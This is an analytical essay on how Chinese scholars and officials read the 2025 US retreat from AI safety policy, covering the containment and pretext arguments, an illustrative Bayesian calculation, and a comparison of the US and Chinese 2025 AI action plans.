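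Cai Cuihong's chronology fits this evidence better. In the Guancha interview, US technology controls begin to expand under Biden, covering chips, manufacturing equipment, software and the fast memory that AI chips need, one after another. By trying to cap China's capability, the Biden administration was arguably already trying to lock in the gap between the two countries.

Lu and Cai do not resolve whether the American aim changed in 2025 or Trump only strengthened an existing logic. If the aim changed, the events of that year cannot confirm what Chinese writers had suspected in 2023. The argument for confirmation therefore depends on the second reading, which the evidence also favours. On that reading, the "new stage" in the paper's title is a matter of degree.

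Other Chinese writers also announced a new phase while describing what was mostly an old policy with new methods. Guo and Feng (2025), in *进攻性技术民族主义与特朗普2.0时期的美国对华人工智能战略*, called the American approach "offensive techno-nationalism". In May 2025, a research team at CICIR, a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security, announced that containment of Chinese AI had officially entered the "Trump 2.0 era", even though Trump had just repealed a Biden rule that limited exports of AI chips around the world. CICIR's *The U.S. Enters the Trump 2.0 Era of AI Containment Against China* (2025) explains that Trump and the chipmaker Nvidia disliked the rule because it burdened American companies and might push other countries towards China. Neither objected that it was too hard on China, and the guidance issued with the repeal targeted Huawei's chips. This is one of the better arguments for continuity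 because it shows how a president can abolish a control without wanting to help the country it restricted.

CICIR said the American strategy was both to spread American technology abroad and to cut off the spread of China's. Ten months later, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance described much the same strategy in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). It said Washington was moving from relying mainly on export controls to also packaging American technology, "and even security standards", for sale to the world.

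### A line that Vance did not say

Lu and Cai quote Vance's Paris speech twice. Their first quotation, on hand-wringing about safety, is close to the original. Before the second, they say that Vance presented deregulation together with deterrence of China. They then quote him as declaring that "algorithmic barriers are the free world's last dyke" (算法壁垒就是自由世界的最后堤坝). A footnote cites the text of the speech at the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents.

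The line quoted in the paper is not in Vance's speech. The Roll Call transcript, which runs from his opening thanks to his closing appeal, does not mention a dyke, an algorithmic barrier or the free world. It mentions algorithms once, in a list of things the United States already has. The closest passage is Vance's promise to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to close adversaries' pathways to dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how the sentence got into the paper. Perhaps a commentator's summary of the speech was mistaken for a quotation.

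The invented line is the most striking statement of intent that Lu and Cai attribute to any American official, and it makes blocking technology sound like the last defence of a civilisation. Vance's actual promise was hostile enough to support a milder version of their point, as do the controls themselves and the Action Plan's call to deny advanced computing to adversaries. Their argument therefore does not depend on the quotation, which should not be attributed to Vance.

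Lu and Cai also omit a sentence from the end of the speech that does not fit their argument. Vance said that his approach "doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window". He gave no details, and one sentence does not outweigh the rest of the speech, but it is consistent with Lu and Cai's own observation that some risk management continued.

### Wording and stated aims

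Pan Yuxiang studied the shift by analyzing the wording of American policy in the October 2025 issue of *China Forum on Science and Technology*. *从技术到权力* (Cai and Wang, 2026) reports Pan's finding that confrontation has increased in Trump's second-term AI strategy while ideas about governance have faded. Cai and Wang do not say which documents Pan compared, how Pan coded them or how large the difference was, so their summary is weak evidence.

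The finding is plausible, given how differently Biden's order and the Action Plan read, but it supports the containment argument less than it seems to. That argument depends on what successive governments kept doing, which cannot be established by analysing only what they wrote. Pan also found that the documents had become more confrontational, and their wording alone cannot show whether hostility had grown or an old hostility had come into the open.

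In *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025), Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre where Fu Ying works, wrote in September that the Trump administration's stated aims, like Biden's, were to maintain American technological leadership and win the global competition. The Trump administration differed in its methods, which included deregulation, a rush to build data centres and power plants, and a large role for conservative technology investors. Xiao attributed much of the Action Plan to the beliefs of these investors, who favour "permissionless innovation" and oppose what they call woke culture.

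This is a weaker kind of continuity. Most of Xiao's article is about what the United States was doing at home, and a government can want to lead without wanting to hold anyone else back. Almost any large country with an AI industry, including China, wants to "win the race." To argue that the United States seeks containment as well as leadership, a writer has to bring in the export controls, as Lu and Cai do.

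Some scholars had argued that American policy toward China was continuous before most of the shift took place. Zhu and Ling (2025), in *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0*, traced American competition with China through four periods since 2017 and wrote that the United States had always tried to suppress China's high technology. Cai Cuihong and the graduate student Wang Biye (2025), in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略*, held that the core of American strategy had survived every change of ruling party. They compared its methods to those of war, such as attrition and denial, and drew part of their evidence from Biden's policies. Both papers appeared in the second issues of their journals for 2025. These scholars already believed in containment before Trump dropped the language of safety, so for them the shift was another case that fitted their theory.

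### Evidence against a constant purpose

CICIR's team, which saw a constant purpose in American policy, predicted in May 2025 that export controls on China would "only tighten, never loosen". Two months later Washington conditionally let American companies resume selling some restricted chips to China, so the prediction was wrong for at least those chips.

Lu and Cai call the resumption a tactical loosening. They argue that the conditions raised costs and made the chips easier to track, while the sales took customers from Huawei and brought the American government money. They may be right about the effect. Cai Cuihong reports that American chip companies themselves warn that a ban would speed up China's efforts to replace their products, so an American strategist might well prefer to sell. But if both refusing to sell chips and selling them count as containment, it is hard to say what American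 chip policy would look like without it.

Trump's own remarks are also difficult to reconcile with this view. When a reporter asked in early 2025 whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, Trump said no and called the company's cheap model "a very good development, not a bad development". The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, called the answer forthright and pragmatic and listed it with the repeal of Biden's order as a signal of the new policy. A president determined to hold back Chinese AI might have been expected to say yes, though an offhand reply is weak evidence of what the Commerce Department will do.

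Some Chinese writers describe American policy as more mixed. In *在良性竞争中共同拓展AI边界*, an article for the Chinese edition of the *Global Times*, the economist Lü Benfu says that the easing of chip controls after trade talks should have been a fresh start for technical cooperation. He blames "some people" in American policy circles for obstructing it with zero-sum thinking, which attributes the hostility to a faction that other Americans might overrule. Zhao and Qiu (2025), in *应对竞争性多极世界*, say that Trump continues to contain China in AI, trade and critical minerals while also seeking strategic stability with it. Zhu and Ling take the continuity of containment for granted but doubt that it can last, pointing to growing disagreement among Americans and to allies with little reason to join a campaign against China.

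The record therefore supports much of the general containment reading. Under both presidents, the United States openly tried to limit China's access to what it needs to build advanced AI. The claim that the United States uses whatever means it has is less well supported, because in 2025 Trump gave up some of those means in return for money and better relations.

### From containment to pretext

When someone drops their stated reason for an action but carries on with it, people suspect that the reason was never the real one. If Washington restricted China in the name of safety, and kept restricting it after losing interest in safety, then safety looks like an excuse and American warnings about AI look insincere.

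This argument works only if Washington justified its controls on safety grounds, and it mostly did not do so for the chip controls. Cai Cuihong describes the small yard as Biden's way of controlling technologies that bear directly on national security. Trump kept both the controls and that justification. The section of Biden's order that covered foreign customers of American cloud companies was labeled a safety measure, but Trump revoked it with the rest of the order, so it did not outlast the label.

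The inference also treats the Biden and Trump administrations as a single actor. Biden's officials wrote the safety rules, and Trump's officials scrapped them. If Trump's officials are willing to restrict China without mentioning safety, that reveals very little about whether Biden's officials meant what they said. Two administrations can agree about China and disagree about safety, which is more or less what Lu and Cai show in their table. They write that Biden gave safety, ethics and civil rights high priority, and they don't suggest that this was for show.

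Lu and Cai give three reasons why the safety language disappeared: doubts about whether enormous investments in AI would pay off, competition from China's cheap open-source models, and the influence of conservative technology investors around David Sacks. None of these implies that the language was a pretext, either. Lu and Cai say these investors believe that regulating AI in advance, in the name of safety or rights, hands the strategic initiative to America's potential rivals. Investors who believe this are unlikely to have seen safety rules as a way to hold China back.

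Lu and Cai come closest to calling safety a pretext when they write that Britain used safety testing to gain a greater say over the technology. The same passage describes the European Union as seeking control of the global agenda through its AI law. They mean that safety institutions give influence to whoever runs them. They could believe this and still think the tests are useful, and the passage does not present the tests as a way to hold China back.

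Other Chinese writers who complained of American pretences in these months were usually not talking about AI safety. The China Academy (2025) asked in May why Washington did not "drop the pretense and target China directly". The pretence was the abstract, neutral wording of earlier chip rules, which new guidance had replaced with a phrase that named Chinese chips. Li Zheng of CICIR made a related complaint in a *Global Times* discussion of Pax Silica, an American scheme to secure supply chains for chips and AI among trusted partners. He objected that Washington had drawn minerals, energy and industrial parks into the same "security narrative" as core technologies (Li, Zhang and Liu, *美国试图拉下一道冷战式“硅幕”*). The word translated as "security", *anquan*, here means national security, not AI safety.

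The argument from continuity therefore does not establish that safety was a pretext. Someone who already believes that Biden's warnings were insincere can fit the events of 2025 into that belief, but those events do not show that the warnings were insincere. None of these scholars offers direct evidence, such as a memorandum or a participant's testimony, that American officials chose a safety measure for its effect on China.

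Several of them also recommend working with the United States on safety, which suggests they do not see the subject as a trick. Lu and Cai end their paper by describing deepfakes, AI attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over military AI as dangers that neither country can manage alone. They propose joint research, agreed limits on conduct and an emergency line like the Cold War hotline. Xiao and Sun each also argue for cooperation in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. Xiao urges Washington not to treat every question of AI governance as one of technological containment or ideological rivalry, and calls safety one of the few areas where the two countries can still have constructive contact.

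Cai Cuihong says that Anthropic gives more weight than its competitors to the safety of frontier models and has publicly supported strict controls on advanced chips. This would be a better starting point for the pretext reading than anything in the argument from continuity, because the same company is concerned about safety and wants to preserve America's advantage. But Cai presents this as a position in a debate among American firms and does not suggest that the concern is false. Later in the interview, Cai proposes that Chinese and American experts look for shared ways to test whether a model makes biological and chemical weapons easier to build, and whether AI agents stray from human objectives as they work.

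## The view that the shift undercut the charge that safety is a pretext

The events of 2025 can also count against the view that AI safety was a pretext for restraining China. A government that needed the pretext would hardly have dropped it just as DeepSeek showed how close Chinese developers had come. The chip controls were still in place, so an excuse for them would still have been useful, yet Vance had mocked safety in public. The simplest explanation is that Trump's officials mostly did not share the Biden officials' worries about AI.

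The retreat went beyond speeches. In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the AI Safety Institute, told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" instead, according to *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* from the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank. The agency probably did not write the instruction with China in mind, since hardly anyone in Beijing would have read it. By December even the international network of safety institutes had dropped "safety" from its name, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes. Chinese delegates in Paris had accused this network of shutting China out, but if it did serve that purpose, it apparently did not need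 the word "safety" to do so.

Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, said in the May 2026 ChinaTalk podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Biden's officials pushed hard to get AI safety onto the agenda for his meetings with Xi. Beijing was unreceptive at first, partly because it resented the export controls, but agreed when it saw little downside. Under Trump, Gewirtz said, Washington did not want such talks at all. Gewirtz has an obvious interest in presenting the Biden team's work as sincere. But if Biden had wanted the talks in order to constrain China, as a skeptic could argue, it would be odd for Trump's officials, who also wanted to hold China back, to refuse them.

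### Whether Washington threw the tool away

Defenders of the pretext reading can reply that Washington dropped safety talk once it began to constrain American firms. The closest argument in Chinese commentary is in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, also from May 2026, which reports that some Chinese observers see a historical pattern. When the American lead in a technology is small, Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails to constrain others, and when the lead is overwhelming, it relies on pressure and restrictions. On this view, Washington could take up and drop safety talk without ever being sincere about it.

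The 2025 shift was the reverse of what the observers' theory predicts. According to Lu and Cai, American models had been a generation ahead before Chinese developers caught up. Washington therefore promoted guardrails while its lead was large and abandoned them after that lead had shrunk.

A version of the pretext charge that focuses on American companies fits the dates better. Biden's reporting requirements applied to whoever trained the largest models under American law, in practice American firms. Washington may have hoped that summits and shared rules would eventually bind Chinese developers too. If so, it had a good reason to free its own companies from the requirements when Chinese models caught up anyway.

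But American technology companies had long used competition with China as an argument against regulation, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. Both men cited China as a reason to avoid safety rules, whereas under the pretext charge, safety rules are a weapon against China.

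Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If so, American officials who wanted to restrain China had little need to use safety as a pretext, because they could cite China itself. Safety could still have been a tool that Washington later discarded, but proponents of that view would have to explain why Washington would have created a tool against China that American companies had resisted and that mainly restricted those companies.

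### A worked example

Bayes' rule can show how much the US shift should change the mind of someone who suspects that safety is a pretext. Under this rule, an event moves belief towards whichever explanation made it more likely. The numbers below are illustrative and are nobody's estimate.

Suppose that at the start of 2025 a Chinese reader thinks there is a 60% chance that safety talk was a pretext, meaning a lasting American device for restraining China, and a 40% chance that it was one administration's sincere concern. Suppose also that a new president then drops the safety talk.

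If the concern was sincere but belonged to Biden's team, a successor from the other party who disliked regulation would quite likely drop it, say with a 70% chance. If it was a lasting tool against China, a successor who also wanted to restrain China would have had a reason to keep it, but he might still have dropped it to help American firms, say with a 35% chance. Weighting these chances by starting beliefs of 60% for pretext and 40% for sincerity gives 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 and 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. The probability of a pretext therefore falls from 60% to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.28), or about 43%.

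So a fairly suspicious reader ought to end up undecided. That is a real change of mind, though far from a refutation, and it depends heavily on the 35%. The next table varies only that number.

| Chance that Washington would drop a pretext | Chance that it would drop one administration's sincere concern | Belief in a pretext afterwards (60% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 18% |
| 35% | 70% | 43% |
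| 60% | 70% | 56% |
| 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 66% |

Someone who thinks no government would ever drop a useful pretext should nearly abandon the charge that safety was one. Someone persuaded by the discarded-tool reply might put the chance of a government dropping such a pretext at 60%, in which case the shift hardly matters. The shift would strengthen the charge only if Washington were more likely to discard a useful tool against its main rival than to drop a worry its new leaders had never shared, which is hard to believe.

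The calculation changes if only Biden's officials used safety as a pretext and Trump's had no part in it. Trump would then have been about as likely to drop the pretext as to drop a sincere concern, so both chances are 70% and belief stays at 60%. The shift is therefore evidence only against the idea that the pretext was settled American policy, and it can't show whether Biden's officials were sincere.

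The chip controls make no difference to these figures, because they would probably have continued whether or not Biden's safety talk was sincere.

The numbers also depend on the US having dropped safety entirely, but the renamed safety institute kept its testing role and was assigned to examine Chinese models. If a government kept the safety policies aimed at China and dropped those that bound Americans, it would look rather as if safety had been a pretext. But Trump also dropped Biden's plan to monitor foreign cloud customers, the policy most useful against China. Since Washington only partly dropped safety, belief in the pretext charge should probably change less than in the table.

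### From misuse to neglect

Chinese scholars' complaint about America changed. In February 2025 the Chinese visitors to Paris objected that Western governments were using safety institutions to write rules without China. By October Lu and Cai were listing "de-ethicalisation" (去伦理化) among the features of American policy. Zhao Minghao, deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies, observed in *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (2026) that American policy had moved from "a risk-governance orientation" to accelerating innovation across the board. In describing the change this way, he accepted that American policy had once been about governing risk.

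The press made the complaint more bluntly. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called being overtaken by China the "biggest risk" in AI, ahead of safety and job losses. In response, *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Liang and Hu, 2026), published in *Science and Technology Daily*, objected that some American politicians had deeply politicised AI. The objection is persuasive only if safety and job losses are real concerns that a finance minister should rank higher.

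The older complaint persisted alongside the newer one, and Geopolitechs found both in the same month of 2026. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States kept casting itself as the leader of the conversation on AI safety, while others argued that if it were truly worried, it would govern its own companies first and stop racing ahead. The *Global Times* also published one of each. On 14 September, Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reported experts who thought that anxiety about China was distorting American priorities. The next day, Chinese observers in *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (Global Times, 2026) described the American debate over slowing AI development as a packaged attempt to contain China.

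A scholar can consistently believe both that the US never meant what it said about safety and that it has now stopped even pretending. One who moves from the first complaint to the second may not have changed their opinion of Biden, so the change of emphasis is weak evidence that the shift persuaded anyone.

It also has other likely causes. Critics of the United States write about the government in office, and from 2025 that government was deregulating. Chinese interest in safety was also growing separately. In the ChinaTalk conversation, Matt Sheehan attributed this largely to the technology's development, and also to Chinese groups that kept raising the subject until the leadership took some interest. His example is a safety framework issued by two bodies under China's internet regulator. The 2024 edition had very little on what Americans would call AI safety, and the 2025 edition said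 more about misuse and loss of control. Scholars who have begun to worry about losing control of AI will notice that Washington has stopped talking about it, regardless of what they once thought of its motives.

### Cai and Wang on power

*From Technology to Power*, as the paper is titled in English, is the fullest Chinese account of how American safety policy weakened. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who sees containment continuing through three administrations, wrote it with Wang Yibo, a master's student at Fudan. It appeared in the second 2026 issue of *Contemporary China and World*.

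Cai and Wang argue that the Obama, first Trump and Biden governments all treated AI as a technical tool for American development, and that their strategies swung between promoting the technology and regulating it. In their account, Biden went furthest towards regulation. His government believed that uncontrolled systems, misuse and algorithmic discrimination could damage social stability and people's rights at home, which would undermine the legitimacy of American democracy and weaken the country in its contest with authoritarian states. Biden therefore gave preventing risk the same priority as technical progress. Cai and Wang cite as evidence the 2023 order and a national security memorandum of October 2024, under which the United States must lead the world in regulating AI safety.

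In Cai and Wang's account, Biden's motive was partly selfish and included rivalry with countries like China. But it gave his administration a reason to actually reduce the risks, because an American AI disaster would embarrass American democracy. If safety were only a pretext, warning about the risks would be enough, whether or not they ever fell. Cai and Wang thus describe a government that was sincere about safety because it was competing, a possibility that can be easy to miss when the only options considered are pretext and sincere concern.

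In Trump's second term, they say, a "power logic" (权力逻辑) replaced the technical one. Trump treats AI as a component of national power and a goal of domestic and foreign policy. He also uses it to display his personal authority, which is why he made a point of repealing Biden's measures. Political loyalists have displaced expert officials in making AI policy. Biden's government supported companies but still saw a need to regulate them, whereas Trump's enlists them as partners in exercising power. In this account, Trump dropped the safety rules because they were Biden's and because they hindered these companies, not to restrain China.

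Cai and Wang see the same change in how Washington chooses its allies. Biden described AI as a contest between democracy and authoritarianism, and he built alliances around shared values. Under Trump, any country willing to adopt American AI systems and respect American export controls can become a "trusted partner". Cai and Wang cite the partnership with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 and Pax Silica, launched that December, for which Washington courted India and the Emirates alongside older allies. They describe this as taking the ideology out of alliances. That slightly overstates the change, since they also quote the Action Plan's goal of leading open models based on American values.

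Safety and shared values had both offered a respectable reason to leave China out. Trump emphasized both much less, but China was still left out. Cai and Wang note that in December 2025 the United States met Japan, Australia, Canada and Britain behind closed doors in Tokyo to discuss the challenge of Chinese AI standards. The United States evidently did not need to talk about safety to hold such a meeting, though Biden may still have found it convenient to do so.

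Cai and Wang argue that the power logic makes disasters more likely. They write that Trump sets no minimum safety standard because he assumes that more advanced technology means more power. They cite a report that the Pentagon had deployed more than 100,000 AI agents through an internal platform, though the number alone does not show that the agents were unsafe. A better example is the March 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic objected to the use of its products in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Cai and Wang conclude that Trump prefers the security of power to the safety of technology, using the same Chinese word, *anquan*, for both "security" and "safety". In their account, companies have to race whether they want to or not, safety work suffers, and the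 danger of misuse and loss of control grows.

In that dispute, two Chinese scholars side with an American company over its safety limits, against the American government. They could not easily do so if they thought American concern about safety was meant to deceive China.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find software flaws and chain them into complete attacks with only simple guidance. On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a review process for new models, similar in spirit to what Trump had repealed. Cai and Wang argue that Trump removes rules when a company's technology strengthens his power and imposes limits when it might threaten that power. Their explanation is about limits on American companies and does not involve China. Someone who believed safety was a pretext could have argued instead that it was back because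 it had become useful against China again.

Events soon confirmed part of it. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes an order of 2 June that set up a framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models but made it voluntary. Three days later, Trump replaced the Biden memorandum that Cai and Wang had cited as a sign of seriousness about safety.

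Cai and Wang's power logic explains too much, because it attributes Trump's actions to power both when he deregulates and when he considers regulating. Their theory would be stronger if they named something Trump could do that would count against it, such as accepting a safety limit that reduced his influence and gained him nothing.

### The tech right

Other Chinese scholars attribute the shift more to the people around Trump than to his character, especially the "tech right", their name for the conservative technology investors and entrepreneurs who backed him in 2024. Cai and Li (2025) gave an early version of this explanation in *The Tech Right and the Transformation of U.S. Technology Security Strategy*. The paper appeared in the *Journal of International Security Studies*, which had published Huang and Yao's warning about American hegemony. It describes a merger of financial interests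 in technology with the demands of national security.

Xiao's article of September 2025 applies the idea to the Action Plan. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was central to drafting both the plan and Trump's AI orders. Xiao's examples of the Biden-era constraints that Trump set out to remove are diversity requirements and environmental rules for data centres. The plan also threatened to withhold federal money from American states with strict AI laws, which Xiao calls "assertive and coercive". Nearly all the targets in this account are American. Xiao does not say whether Biden's safety policy was honest, and the explanation does not depend on the answer.

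*The Tech Right and Adjustment of the Trump 2.0 Administration's AI Policy* (Zhang Chengxin, 2026), published in *International Forum*, offers a more general theory. Zhang, who teaches at Shandong University's School of Marxism, describes the tech right as at once an elite that controls technology capital, a set of beliefs that combines libertarianism with faith in accelerating technology, and an interest group centred on former PayPal executives. It works through appointments, lobbying, ideas and public opinion. Zhang credits it with looser regulation, more computing infrastructure and wider military use of AI, but also says it has intensified competition with China.

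If a faction with long-standing beliefs won an election and then acted on them, that can explain why safety talk disappeared without any hidden purpose. In the worked example, this raises the chance that Washington would drop a concern that one administration sincerely held. If that chance is set at 90% and the chance of dropping a pretext is returned to 35%, the suspicious reader's estimate that safety was a pretext falls from 60% to 37%.

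The tech-right explanation does not weaken the general containment reading and may strengthen it. In *Rise of "Silicon Valley Right" Reshaping Tech Landscape*, Zhang Monan (2026), of the Chinese think tank CCIEE, describes the tech right as demanding full deregulation at home and a technological blockade of China abroad, and finds it contradictory to praise free markets while asking the state to block trade. Zhang Monan also warns that deregulation raises the risk of data breaches, discrimination and disinformation. The article thus combines the complaint about containment with the complaint about neglect, without relying on the charge that safety is a pretext. However, it makes the tech right sound more united than it was. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and Zhang Chengxin counts internal division among the limits on the group's influence.

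If the tech right was the reason Washington had dropped safety, Washington should have returned to it when that group lost influence. Events in 2026 provided a rough test. Sacks announced in March that he was stepping away from his White House role, and by May a safety movement among Trump's supporters was threatening to overtake the pro-technology camp, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026). The White House began considering model reviews at about the same time. But Mythos had appeared in between, and Gewirtz thinks Mythos changed the administration's mind, so the timing fits either explanation.

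### The retraction nobody wrote

No Chinese author appears to have said outright that the shift disproved the charge that safety is a pretext. Cai and Wang come closest, since they treat Biden's safety rules as real regulation, but they never mention the charge. Xiao wrote in *Foreign Policy* in September 2026 that the United States and China were starting to converge on the importance of AI safety. Xiao cited statements by the heads of American and Chinese laboratories, which do not establish either government's motives.

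Few Chinese scholars had made the charge in print before 2025, so a lack of retractions does not show that scholars still believe it. Many Chinese readers may never have believed it, in which case Trump had no suspicion to remove. The day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, the popular WeChat account AI Era published what AI Frontiers calls a faithful and earnest summary.

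A retraction would also have been awkward to publish. The author would have had to credit the Biden administration with good faith while its chip controls were still in force, which would have been unpopular in China and might have looked naive. This is a guess about incentives, and nobody has documented a scholar holding back for that reason. Someone may well have made the argument in a private meeting or an obscure post.

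It is reasonable to infer from Trump's retreat that Biden's concern for AI safety had been sincere, but that argument had no visible place in Chinese public debate. By late 2026 the dispute had moved to a different question. That October, Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, argued in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes the risks of AI seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

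## The view that the shift let China claim responsible governance

After Washington retreated from AI safety and named dominance as its goal, Chinese writers could present China as the country that wanted to govern AI for everyone's benefit, whether or not they believed Biden had been sincere about safety. The fullest version of this claim came at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai, which opened on 26 July 2025, three days after America's AI Action Plan came out. That day Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI, and the conference issued a plan for governing the technology worldwide.

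### Li Qiang's speech and the proposed organisation

Li, who ranks second in the Chinese leadership, said AI must remain a tool under human control and should become an international public good (Xinhua, *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework*, 2025). The risks he mentioned were hallucination (false information presented as fact by a model), deepfakes and "AI proliferation" (Cao, *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance*, *China Daily*, 2025). Hallucination and deepfakes are everyday problems, but "proliferation" could include something more serious.

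*Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, summed up Li's advice as wider access to AI, more cooperation on innovation, and stronger joint governance. Li was most critical when he discussed access. He said that a few countries and companies held the key resources, and that monopolies, controls and restrictions would turn AI into "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises". That translation is from a Bloomberg report on the South African site TechCentral. Li named no country, but *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports that he also complained about a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent. Most listeners must have recognised the reference to American export controls. Xinhua's English report left out both the "exclusive game" and the chips, which made the speech look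 more cooperative than it was.

Li could have made the same complaint under Biden, who also restricted chips. None of these reports describes him criticising Washington for dropping safety.

The organisation he proposed was later named the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told *China Daily* that it was a response to a call from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and would help countries work together on innovation and "achieve common development and prosperity". China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters and offered to discuss terms with any country that wanted to join. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, an American commentator who often writes on China, listed WAICO's goals in *Beijing's initiative promotes global AI governance* (Kuhn, 2025). It would match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, train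 people in poorer countries, and coordinate national rules and technical standards. Most of this is development work, and in July 2025 WAICO was still only a proposal. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement a year later.

### The thirteen actions

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the conference's plan as published in full by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, opens with the idea that AI is "an international public good that benefits humanity" and brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. It lists six principles, followed by thirteen actions. The principles are AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

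The first four points are about growth. They call on everyone to seize the opportunities of AI, and on governments to encourage innovation and "reduce and remove technology barriers". They also call for using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and farms and to reduce poverty, and for building clean power, data centres and computing capacity faster. They include a promise to "assist the Global South in truly accessing and utilizing AI".

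Actions 5 to 9 cover the conditions for that growth. Developers should build open-source communities across borders. Countries should create high-quality data together, perhaps through a global sharing platform, and agree on standards for the energy and water that AI uses. Existing international bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union should set technical standards. Governments should be "leaders and pacesetters" in using AI for public services and regularly assess the safety of these systems.

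Action 10 of the July plan covers safety. It calls for timely risk assessments, "categorized and tiered management approaches" (stricter treatment for riskier systems), a system for testing AI, and shared information about threats and emergencies. It also calls for better protection of training data, more research on interpretability, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. A Western safety researcher would recognise most of these items, but the plan sets no thresholds and names no catastrophe. It doesn't mention biological weapons, and the words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear in the English text. The plan is milder than the initiative that CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions, handed out in Paris five months earlier, which used both words but had much less official weight.

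Actions 11 and 12 contain most of the diplomacy. They "take the U.N. as the main channel" for helping developing countries close the digital divide, with respect for "national sovereignty and developmental differences". They support two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. They also ask the leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories, training programmes and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition could benefit China considerably. Chinese visitors to Paris had feared that Western safety institutes would write the tests for everybody. If countries accepted each other's assessments, a Chinese developer could rely on a Chinese one.

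Action 13 calls for companies, researchers and think tanks to take part alongside governments. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University and attended the conference, found this interesting. He said in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* that China has traditionally wanted governments alone to run the internet (Hendrix, 2025).

The plan is not binding. It has no deadlines or budget, only calls for "all parties" to act. Webster called the language "pretty fluffy" and noted that it commits the Chinese government to nothing specific. The foreign ministry published the text, but the conference formally issued it, so Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* treats it as a sign of where Chinese policy is heading rather than as an instruction to anyone. The American plan isn't law either, but it assigns tasks to named agencies.

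It is also unclear who drafted the plan, which uses "we" without saying who that is. Webster observed that no other government or organisation had signed on to support it. Chinese commentators nevertheless described it as a joint product. One credited China "with its international partners" and another "China and global partners", but neither named a partner. More than a thousand officials and others from China and abroad attended the conference's opening, but their attendance does not show that they agreed to its documents.

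### The two plans side by side

| | America's AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, 26 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Win a race for global dominance and have other countries adopt American AI | Spread the benefits of AI through "global solidarity", especially to poorer countries |
| Risk | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with testing by named agencies | Risk assessment, tiered management and testing in general terms, with no agency in charge |
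| Openness | Open models "founded on American values", exports to allies, no advanced chips for adversaries | Open-source communities across borders, fewer technology barriers, free flow of "non-sensitive" resources |
| International bodies | Counter Chinese influence in them and promote rules that favour innovation | The UN as main channel, with existing bodies setting technical standards |

The plans differ most in purpose, and this comparison suits China best. The Chinese plan gives countries with no AI industry a role as partners with rights, while the American plan offers technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" and warns against depending on America's rivals.

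China's claim to responsible governance is weakest on frontier AI risk. Just Security found the American approach to these dangers "more sophisticated and detailed" than China's, even though the White House avoided the phrase "AI safety". One reason may be that the United States was ahead in developing AI. The White House wrote, in the text kept by AGORA, that the risks in American models "are likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess. Several people in China similarly told Webster that they expected the Americans to encounter the dangers first because they were further ahead. That is a sensible reason for China to wait and watch, but it does little to support a claim to lead the world on governance.

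Both governments hoped that foreigners would build on their country's open models. Webster could not work out how the Chinese drafters meant AI to be both open and "controllable". A developer can't take back a model once anyone can download it, and he found no good answer in either plan about when a model becomes too dangerous to release.

Webster gave an idealistic explanation for China's attachment to the United Nations, that every country belongs to it, and a self-interested one, that China has a veto there. But the veto exists only in the Security Council, and China's 2024 AI resolution went through the General Assembly, where no country has one. China's advantage there is probably that developing countries hold most of the seats.

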